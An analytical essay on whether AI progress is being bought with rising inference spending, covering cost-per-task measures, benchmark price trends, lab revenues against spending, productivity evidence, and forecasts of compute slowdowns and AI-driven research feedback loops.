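The cost per task is what a user pays for one attempt. The cost per hour of human work replaced is the cost per task divided by the time a skilled person would need for the same task, however long the model takes. The cost at fixed ability is the lowest price, at a given date, of doing a particular task at a particular success rate.

In this invented example, a developer releases a new model every year:

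| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Cost of a task that long | $2 | $20 | $64 |
| Cost per hour of human work | $2 | $5 | $4 |
| Cost of a one-hour task at 50% success | $2 | $0.50 | $0.10 |

In the first year, the cost per task rises tenfold while task length rises only fourfold, so the developer has bought part of the progress with extra spending. In the second year, the cost per task rises more slowly than task length, so the hourly cost falls. The one-hour task gets cheaper in both years. Someone could therefore use the same models to argue either that AI is getting more expensive or that it is getting cheaper.

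A rising hourly cost only becomes a problem if the rise continues. If people charge $100 an hour for this work, a model that costs $5 an hour is still much cheaper. But if its cost kept rising 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $100 an hour in a little over three years.

### Ord's reading of METR's chart

In December 2025, Ord applied this test to METR's time horizons in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* There was good reason to suspect rising costs, because over seven years the number of parameters in models had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Without efficiency gains, together these increases would have multiplied the compute per task by about 400 million.

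METR's total spending can't show whether progress came from spending more per task, because METR tests the best a model can do by letting it work until its performance stops improving, and sometimes for far longer. Ord used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5 that shows the time horizon each model reaches as its spending limit rises. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1. The cheapest such line that touches a model's curve marks its "sweet spot", where the model does an hour's worth of human work at the lowest cost. Beyond that point, returns diminish. Ord also marked a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only about 1%.

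| | Cost per hour of human work at a cheap point on the curve | At a more expensive point |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of its final plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. For a 1.5-hour task, o3 costs $525 and fails half the time, while a person costs $180.

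Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't keep growing, and practical uses of AI will fall further behind the trend.

The evidence has large gaps, as Ord points out. The chart covers only a few models and doesn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR also estimated the cost of OpenAI's models from the price of o1, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 might be several times lower. Without those two models, little in the table would look expensive.

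### Longer tasks naturally cost more

Greenblatt (2026) replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that spending per task can rise because a model is doing more work or because it is using more compute for the same amount of work. A person charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but this doesn't mean they have become less efficient. Similarly, even a very good model needs more tokens to write a large program than a small one.

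Greenblatt therefore measures cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If an old model does one-hour tasks for 3% of the human price and a new model does four-hour tasks for 3%, the cost per task has quadrupled, but the developer could repeat this step many times without AI becoming uncompetitive. If the new model instead costs 30% of the human price, another increase of that size would make it more expensive than a person.

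The post's charts use invented data, and Greenblatt only suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind. Redwood Research's version of the post is subtitled "Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling". Greenblatt allowed for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more compute relative to what a human would cost.

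Greenblatt had assumed that doubling spending at first doubles the length of the tasks a model can do, as it would for a person, before returns level off. In the comments on Greenblatt's post, Ord replied that the early part of METR's curves looks even better. Judging by eye, Ord thought some horizons grew as the fifth power of spending or faster, so doubling the budget would make tasks at least 32 times as long. This strengthens the case for treating the early part of the curve separately from the flat part. But Ord also noted that saturation points can become more expensive per hour even when the newer model does better at every budget, because the newer model keeps improving up to a higher level of spending. Users aren't worse off, since they can stop at the old budget and still get a better result.

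Greenblatt then questioned the curves themselves. They show how an agent scores when its run is cut off early, which isn't the best it could do with a small budget. An agent that waits until its budget has nearly run out to answer gets no credit if it is stopped halfway, although it might have answered sooner if told to. GPT-5 held back answers in this way. Ord accepted the objection, which casts doubt on both the steep early slopes and the high hourly figures.

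METR's records of individual runs include the number of tokens used, so we can check spending more directly. At public token prices, successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of the human price, with no upward trend from older to newer models. Even if we count only successes that cost at most 1/32 of the human price, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024.

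These costs are much lower than Ord's mainly because his are based on spending limits rather than the amounts actually spent. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but on METR's chart it needs a limit of over $10 to reach a horizon that long. The limit has to be high enough to pay for successes on much longer tasks, which also raise the horizon, but Ord's method divides it by the length of a shorter task.

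The 3% figure is rough because the records don't separate input tokens from output tokens, which have different prices, and because models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. But these problems would have to get worse with each generation of models to hide a strong upward trend. On this evidence, most of the growth in time horizons did not come from paying more per hour of work.

### When the questions stay the same

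*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. The cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Because each benchmark is a fixed set of questions, longer tasks can't explain the increase.

To see how much this spending mattered, the team compared how fast scores rose per year, in log-odds, with and without adjusting for cost. They used models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Adjusting for cost cut the rate of improvement by almost half on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. It cut the rate by only about 15% on practice papers for the AIME mathematics exam and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

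So extra spending accounted for much of the measured progress on science questions, as Ord suspected, but for much less in mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more in those two subjects without directly raising the cost of running a model. The estimates are uncertain, especially for SWE-bench Verified, which had only 13 data points. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost made no difference, but seven are too few to separate the effects of cost and time.

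### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

The same study measured how quickly the price of a given score fell:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified is consistent with no fall in prices. On GPQA Diamond, the price of scoring in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

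Falling prices can reflect competition and cheaper chips as well as better methods. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with downloadable weights, which any company can host, leaving little room for high profit margins. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better methods cut prices about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses their estimate of 3.22 times a year for GPQA Diamond, although it notes that other measures of efficiency give much higher figures.

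Some of those higher figures are based on prices per token rather than per question. Epoch AI found that the per-token price of reaching various scores fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions. But reasoning models use many more tokens per question. A model that costs half as much per token but uses five times as many tokens costs 2.5 times as much per question.

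In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and gives a very rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. In its example from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

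The price of a given score can fall while the price of the best score rises. Suppose inference gets ten times cheaper in a year, but beating the record takes 100 times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one. If that is ten times too expensive for most users, it would become affordable in 12 to 17 months if prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A high launch price would delay practical use without preventing it. The delay would grow, as Ord expects, only if each generation launched at a higher price relative to human labour.

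The cost of real work may not fall as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Epoch AI points out that small models trained on a larger model's answers do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. There may also be a size below which no model can be a capable general agent, however it is trained.

### The example of o3 and ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 came close to human performance on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a cost of $27 a puzzle in the cheaper of two modes, compared with about $5 for a person. ARC Prize expected the model's costs to become competitive fairly soon.

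If the price had since fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the same performance would cost between $0.27 and $1.08 a puzzle in December 2026, well below the human price. But the $27 was an estimate, and after OpenAI published prices for o1-pro, a more expensive model, Data Phoenix reported a new estimate of about $200 for the same mode. Two years of the same price falls would bring that to between $2 and $8, which might or might not be below the human price.

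The other mode used about 172 times as much compute. It therefore cost about $4,600 a puzzle by the first estimate and $34,000 by the second, while Gundlach and colleagues give about $3,000. Even the $4,600 would fall to no less than $46 after two years. The released version of o3 can't settle the matter because, The Decoder reports, it differs substantially from the preview.

The price of achieving lower scores fell quickly. According to The Decoder, o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, for about five cents a puzzle, while the older o1-pro needed about $11 for a comparable result. That is a 220-fold difference, but o1-pro was an unusually expensive baseline, so a proper measure would start from the cheapest model that could reach 21% when o1-pro came out.

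### Measures that include the budget

In *Metrics of Model Ability*, METR (2026) compares ways to rate an agent whose score depends on how much it spends. An invented example shows how they differ:

| Spending | Old agent's score | New agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| $100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| $1,000 | 42 | 75 | 75 |
| $10,000 | 43 | 80 | 95 |

On a $100 budget, the old agent scores 40 and the new agent scores 60. The cost of scoring 40 falls from $100 to $10. The new agent can also score 75, which the old agent couldn't do even for $10,000, and neither comparison measures this. Research that METR cites found that gains between generations come mainly from this kind of wider reach and from greater reliability, and less from efficiency.

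MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. Spending more per task can therefore replace some but not all training, at a rate close to the one Ord used for reinforcement learning.

The expenditure horizon, which METR introduced in July 2026, is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. In the table, it rises from $100 to $1,000. Extra spending doesn't lengthen an agent's horizon if a person would have used the money better, so the measure answers Ord's worry well. METR first applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly.

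The measure has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget, and it becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. In both cases, we can still compare what a person and the agent cost at the same score. A score of 40 costs $100 with a person and $10 with the new agent, so the agent costs a tenth as much.

### Mistakes in comparing costs

List prices are easy to find, so people often use them in place of costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices for the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years, or fall by a factor of about 1.9 a year. This is much slower than the fall in price at a fixed score, partly because each year's cheap models are also better than the previous year's. A list price also includes the seller's profit and leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs $3 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success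 costs $10 on average, plus the cost of checking the answers.

A score that counts only the best of many attempts can leave out most of the cost. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, but at 20 times the cost. METR quotes the extreme case of AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Repeated attempts are a reasonable strategy when a program can check the answers cheaply. Otherwise someone has to pick out the right answer, and common automatic methods for doing this stop improving after several hundred attempts.

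The third mistake is comparing models at different budgets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* helps readers avoid it by plotting score against cost per task and joining the points for one model at different levels of reasoning. Equal budgets don't always make a comparison fair, though, because an agent that is told it has $10 to spend may plan differently from one that is stopped without warning after spending $10.

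The software around the model also affects its score and cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard set-up and 99.9% for $19,000 with another. The standard set-up carried forward only the notes the model selected, while the other preserved its reasoning between requests, so it could reuse earlier work. Anyone who compared the first result with another model's result in the second set-up would badly underestimate GPT-6 Astra's ability and overestimate its cost.

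## Comparing the economic value with the bill

A model that does a task for 3% of what a person would charge can still lose its developer money, because the revenue must also help pay for training, which costs 3.5 times as much each year. Whether scaling is worth its price depends on how fast its economic value grows compared with total spending.

Ord's essay for Forethought argues that companies might sensibly pay for poor technical returns, partly because a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any earlier experiment and the possible reward was very large. On the most ambitious view, AI might replace more than half of all human labour. The value could therefore exceed the cost for a long time, even if each step brought less per dollar than the last.

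The other reason is that value might grow faster than spending. Each extra dollar would then bring in more value than the one before, which Ord thinks would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Profits from one model could pay for the next until something other than money ran out, such as electricity, chips or training data.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post. He concedes Ord's complaint in the first observation, which is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The third is that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", so Altman saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. The post offers no evidence for the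 third observation, and OpenAI needed that investment.

### How fast value has to grow

Under logarithmic returns, every b points of quality Q take ten times as much compute C, so Q = a + b log₁₀ C. If a unit of compute costs p, the cost of reaching quality Q is

pC = p × 10^((Q − a)/b)

This is exponential in Q. Now suppose that value starts at V₀ when Q equals a, and that every further b points multiply it by m. The value per dollar is

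V/(pC) = (V₀/p) × (m/10)^((Q − a)/b)

If m is 10, value keeps pace with cost. If m is smaller, each step brings less value per dollar than the one before. If value grows more slowly than exponentially with the score, it eventually falls behind cost. For example, if value were the cube of a test score, tripling the score from 20 to 60 would multiply the value by 27. But if every ten points take ten times the compute, the cost rises 10,000-fold.

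Super-exponential growth, in which m keeps rising, is a stronger condition than the argument requires. It is also hard to test because intelligence has no natural unit. Spending and value are both measured in dollars, however, so we can check whether ten times the spending brings more than ten times the value. Better methods and cheaper chips make this easier to achieve over time.

The table shows two invented cases. The middle column matches Ord's worry that ten times the compute might bring only five times the revenue.

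| Spending | Value if each step multiplies it by 5 | Value if each step multiplies it by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $10 billion | $25 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $125 billion | $80 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $625 billion | $1,600 billion |

In the middle column, scaling pays well at first, but a sensible company would stop at $100 billion, because the next step costs another $900 billion and adds only $500 billion of value. In the right-hand column, the company loses money at the first three levels and makes $600 billion at the fourth. Early profits or losses therefore don't show whether further scaling will be profitable.

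In the right-hand column, spending also creates more value when it is concentrated in one company. Two companies that spent $500 billion each would create about $1,300 billion of value between them, $300 billion less than one company that spent the full $1,000 billion.

But companies may also spend heavily just to keep up with competitors. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, a company that stops training new models will soon earn little from its old ones. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price competition could therefore produce the same race to invest even without increasing returns.

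### What better models do for professionals

The economist Ali Merali has run two experiments on how a model's training compute affects the people who use it. The first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and earned a bonus if three experts gave a translation an average grade of at least 6 out of 7.

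Access to any of the models cut the average time from about ten minutes to seven. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points and increased earnings per minute by 16.1%. Translators who had been slow without AI gained over four times as much speed from larger models as fast translators did. The largest model used only a little more than a hundred times the training compute of the smallest.

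Another paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), reports the second experiment, in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of model progress cut the time by 8%. A tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 6%, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

A worker who takes 12.3% less time produces 14% more per hour, and one who takes 6% less time produces about 6% more. These gains are far too small for value to grow as fast as cost, because ten times the compute would have to produce ten times the value.

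Scaling can still be worth the money, because one trained model can serve a huge number of workers. Suppose a model helps ten million people who earn $50,000 each, and each tenfold increase in training spending raises their output by 6%. That gain is worth $30 billion a year. Moving from a $1 billion training run to a $10 billion one costs $9 billion, so it pays for itself within four months. The next tenfold step costs $90 billion and takes three years to pay off, and the one after that costs $900 billion and takes 30 years. Poor returns are worth paying for when they apply to a very large base, as Ord argues, but only for a limited number of steps.

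Both experiments measured how well AI assists people, but the value of AI may grow faster when it replaces them. On analytical tasks in the second experiment, models working alone gained 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The best scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. But people who used AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. A company that trusted the strongest model to work alone would get better reports and save most of the labour, so value could jump once nobody needs to check the work.

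The experiment gives less reason to expect this for tasks with several steps and outside tools. On those tasks, newer models saved only 4.8% more time each year, and that gain could be due to chance. However, participants used a simple chatbot with few tools, so the result probably understates what current agents can do.

Merali projects that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, up from 6.9% in the 2024 paper. Merali gets the newer figure by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of the cost (57%) and an average productivity gain of 175%. This assumes that people use the time saved to do 2.75 times as much of the same work, and that the extra work is just as valuable. If they did only as much as before, they would save 64% of the labour, and using 64% instead of 175% would give about 7%.

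### Revenue against spending

Company accounts show what customers pay. The table compares the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of its figures are calculated from reported profit margins.

| | Revenue, Q2 | Revenue, Q3 | Adjusted costs, Q2 | Adjusted costs, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $9.4 billion | $14.5 billion |

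The adjusted costs leave out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Anthropic's adjusted costs also leave out the cost of matching its employees' charitable donations. With all costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

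OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% and its costs by 24%, which is consistent with increasing returns. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% and its costs by 54%, which suggests the opposite. One quarter is too short to show whether returns are increasing, especially since Nolan reports that Anthropic was paying much more for short-term computing power than under its long-term contracts.

Growth over a full year gives the increasing-returns argument more support. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 12-fold from $1.4 billion, and OpenAI's almost tripled, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Their combined revenue grew more than fivefold, while Epoch AI estimates that their compute bills have been growing three- to fourfold a year. But revenue can also grow because more customers learn about a product, so better models may not account for all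 of the growth.

Losses are hard to interpret when spending grows this fast, because this year's revenue comes largely from models the company paid for earlier. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model in its first year. In the second year, that model earns $2 billion, and the company spends $4 billion on a new model that will earn $8 billion. Each model earns twice what it cost, yet the company loses $2 billion in the second year.

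OpenAI's losses have shrunk relative to its revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) cites reported audited accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the loss was $1.35 per dollar of revenue, including stock-based pay. But the loss is still growing in absolute terms. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in one quarter.

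Different accounting methods complicate revenue comparisons. If a cloud company sells $100 of a laboratory's services and keeps $20, the laboratory can record revenue of either $100 or $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic records the full amount, which makes its revenue look larger relative to that of companies that record only their share. Profit in dollars is the same either way, because a laboratory that records $100 also counts the partner's $20 as a cost.

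Annualised revenue, which projects a short recent period over a whole year, adds to the confusion. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Counting partners' sales differently can create such a gap even if no customers leave.

Much of the spending depends on revenue that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) finds that capital spending by five large technology companies rose from $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. It should pass $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their operations bring in. These companies also build for purposes other than AI laboratories, but the total is far above the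 combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was running at $108 billion a year in the third quarter.

### Looking for the gains in national statistics

Sceptics reply that revenue isn't the same as economic benefit. A company that pays $1 million for AI and saves $3 million gains $2 million that the laboratory's accounts don't show. The laboratory would receive the same revenue from a company that paid $1 million for a trial that saved nothing. Fortune (2026) describes business investment in AI as surging because companies forecast a productivity boom, so some of today's revenue may come from companies paying for benefits they expect but haven't yet seen.

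Real benefits should eventually raise productivity, or output per hour worked. US productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

AI probably explains little of the improvement in productivity so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this accounts for little of the national change. Imas is more optimistic in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, and by March 2026 saw signs of gains from AI in revised data.

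Gross domestic product (GDP) can be misleading here, because building data centres raises it even if nobody uses them productively. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the construction boom has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying rise in share prices. These figures measure the effects of spending on AI, not what AI produces. Furman also sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

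Limited use is one likely reason. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, summarised in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the share at 69%, so the estimate depends heavily on which firms researchers ask and how. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards et al., 2026) found that adoption among US firms was widespread but shallow, and that executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains showed.

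National statistics could also fail to show a valuable gain. Suppose AI makes workers 10% more productive on a tenth of all work, which raises output by 1%. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A routine revision changed the Bureau's estimate for the year to the third quarter of 2026 by the same amount, from 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. Yet 1% of US GDP is about $340 billion a year, three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning and about two-fifths of annual US spending on data centres and their equipment.

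## Projecting progress under each reading

A pessimistic reader of the scaling laws expects progress to last only while the inputs grow exponentially. Once money, electricity, chips or data run short, capability should rise more slowly, however good the models already are. An optimist replies that developers can still spend far more, that better algorithms can make up for missing compute, and that AI systems will do enough of the research to maintain or even raise the pace. Both readings allow for rapid progress while training compute grows fivefold a year, so they differ mainly on what happens when that growth slows.

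### What slower growth in compute would do

Under logarithmic returns, yearly progress is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Ord's figures were fourfold growth in compute and a threefold gain from algorithms, or 12-fold together. Suppose compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Effective compute then grows threefold a year, and

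new pace / old pace = ln 3 / ln 12 = 1.10 / 2.48 = 0.44

An index that had gained 14 points a year would gain about 6. The time horizon would still grow exponentially, but a doubling time of seven months would lengthen to 16 months.

The return on each tenfold increase in compute cancels out of this ratio. Poor returns therefore don't make progress more sensitive to a slowdown, although they do make it more expensive to avoid one.

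The calculation assumes that algorithms improve just as fast without extra compute. But researchers test ideas by training models, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips may find fewer improvements. The last column of the table instead assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

| Growth in compute per year | Pace of progress if algorithms still improve threefold a year | Pace if algorithmic progress slows with compute |
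|---|---|---|
| 4× | 100% | 100% |
| 3× | 88% | 79% |
| 2× | 72% | 50% |
| None | 44% | 0% |

The two assumptions lead to similar projections if compute growth slows mildly. If compute stops growing altogether, progress continues at nearly half its old pace under one assumption and eventually stalls under the other.

### A forecast based on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Their model has two equations:

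Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply C. E is the compute used for experiments. A higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a higher λ means extra experiments help more.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. When compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at rate g,

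growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% increase in effective compute. As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check whether γ is constant, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since algorithms hardly differ within each family. Doubling the training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%, and a single slope fitted both families well. The evidence is limited because the team estimated many horizons from benchmark scores and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

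Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They project that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than under the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months for two years and every 12 months after that. A milestone four doublings away arrives on time, one six doublings away is a year late, and one ten doublings away is three years late.

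The delays also depend on whether returns diminish. When the team allowed for the slight levelling off, the projected delay for week-long tasks was seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference. With them included, halving the growth rate of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The paper's dates, which assume a doubling time of seven months, already look far too late. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Month-long tasks are two doublings away, so at the current doubling time of about four months, AI would be able to finish them in the summer of 2027.

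The horizon's growth rate rose by about three-quarters without a comparable rise in the growth rate of training compute, which is also a problem for the model itself. Something the model leaves out, such as the move to reinforcement learning, must have helped. Slower growth in compute could still slow progress, as the model predicts, but how much it would do so is less certain than the equation suggests.

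### How long can compute keep growing?

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. If this spending grew 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs does, it would reach about $176 billion in 2028 and more than $2 trillion in 2030, or about 6% of US GDP. Spending growth will almost certainly have to slow before then.

Chip supply also limits how fast training compute can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of new computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year, so a laboratory whose training compute grows fivefold a year must double its share of that supply annually. If it started at 5%, it would need 80% after four years and more than the whole supply after five.

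Laboratories also need chips to serve customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Higher demand brings in money for chips, but it also raises the opportunity cost of training, because the laboratory could have earned revenue by using the same chips to serve customers.

Even a bullish forecast of spending implies slower growth in compute. In the interview *Dylan Patel*, chip analyst Patel (2026) expects total AI capital spending to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. Five large technology companies should invest about $800 billion in 2026. If spending starts at that level and totals $10 trillion from 2026 to 2030, it has to grow by about half each year. Chip performance per dollar has been rising about 49% a year, so the amount of compute bought would grow only a little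 more than twofold annually. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to outbid everyone else, which could let their compute grow faster for a while.

Opinions differ on whether financing will become a problem sooner. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) reported in October that lenders were growing fearful and exasperated. Shares tied to AI fell sharply the following month.

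A fall in share prices makes raising money more expensive, but companies can still do it. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling about 5% of itself, but if its value falls by a quarter, it has to sell 6.7%. Nervous lenders are a greater risk. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that laboratories must pay for successive research cycles while also securing the infrastructure to serve customers. If they can't borrow, they may have to choose between the two.

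Data could run short as well. In small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, better data accounted for more of the efficiency gain than better model designs did, so a shortage of good new text could slow what looks like algorithmic progress. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have.

Together, these figures suggest that rapid growth could continue through 2027 and that a marked slowdown is likely between 2028 and 2030. A financing crisis could bring the slowdown forward, while a large enough rise in revenue could delay it.

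### When AI improves AI research

A slowdown in compute would matter much less if AI systems did enough of the research themselves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, with seven other economists, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power.

Projected progress depends on a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model makes research more productive, and the research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these links gives the strength of the loop. If it is 0.6, an initial gain of 10 leads to a further gain of 6, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. If it is 1.2, the same initial gain leads to further gains of 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and they keep growing.

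Whitfill, Cunningham and their colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. In the long run, that could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without feedback, but only while outside inputs kept growing. So even if AI sped up research a great deal, the pessimist could still be right that progress depends on inputs. But the estimate is uncertain, and the paper finds that the return has been rising.

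*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold and warns that the speed of progress alone doesn't reveal which side of it we are on. Rapid progress can have other causes, and a loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

The loop could also weaken if AI is good at improving only some parts of training. Suppose two parts each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from 100 to 55. Making the same part a thousand times cheaper would only bring the total down to about 50. Progress would then speed up only temporarily, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a "growth spurt".

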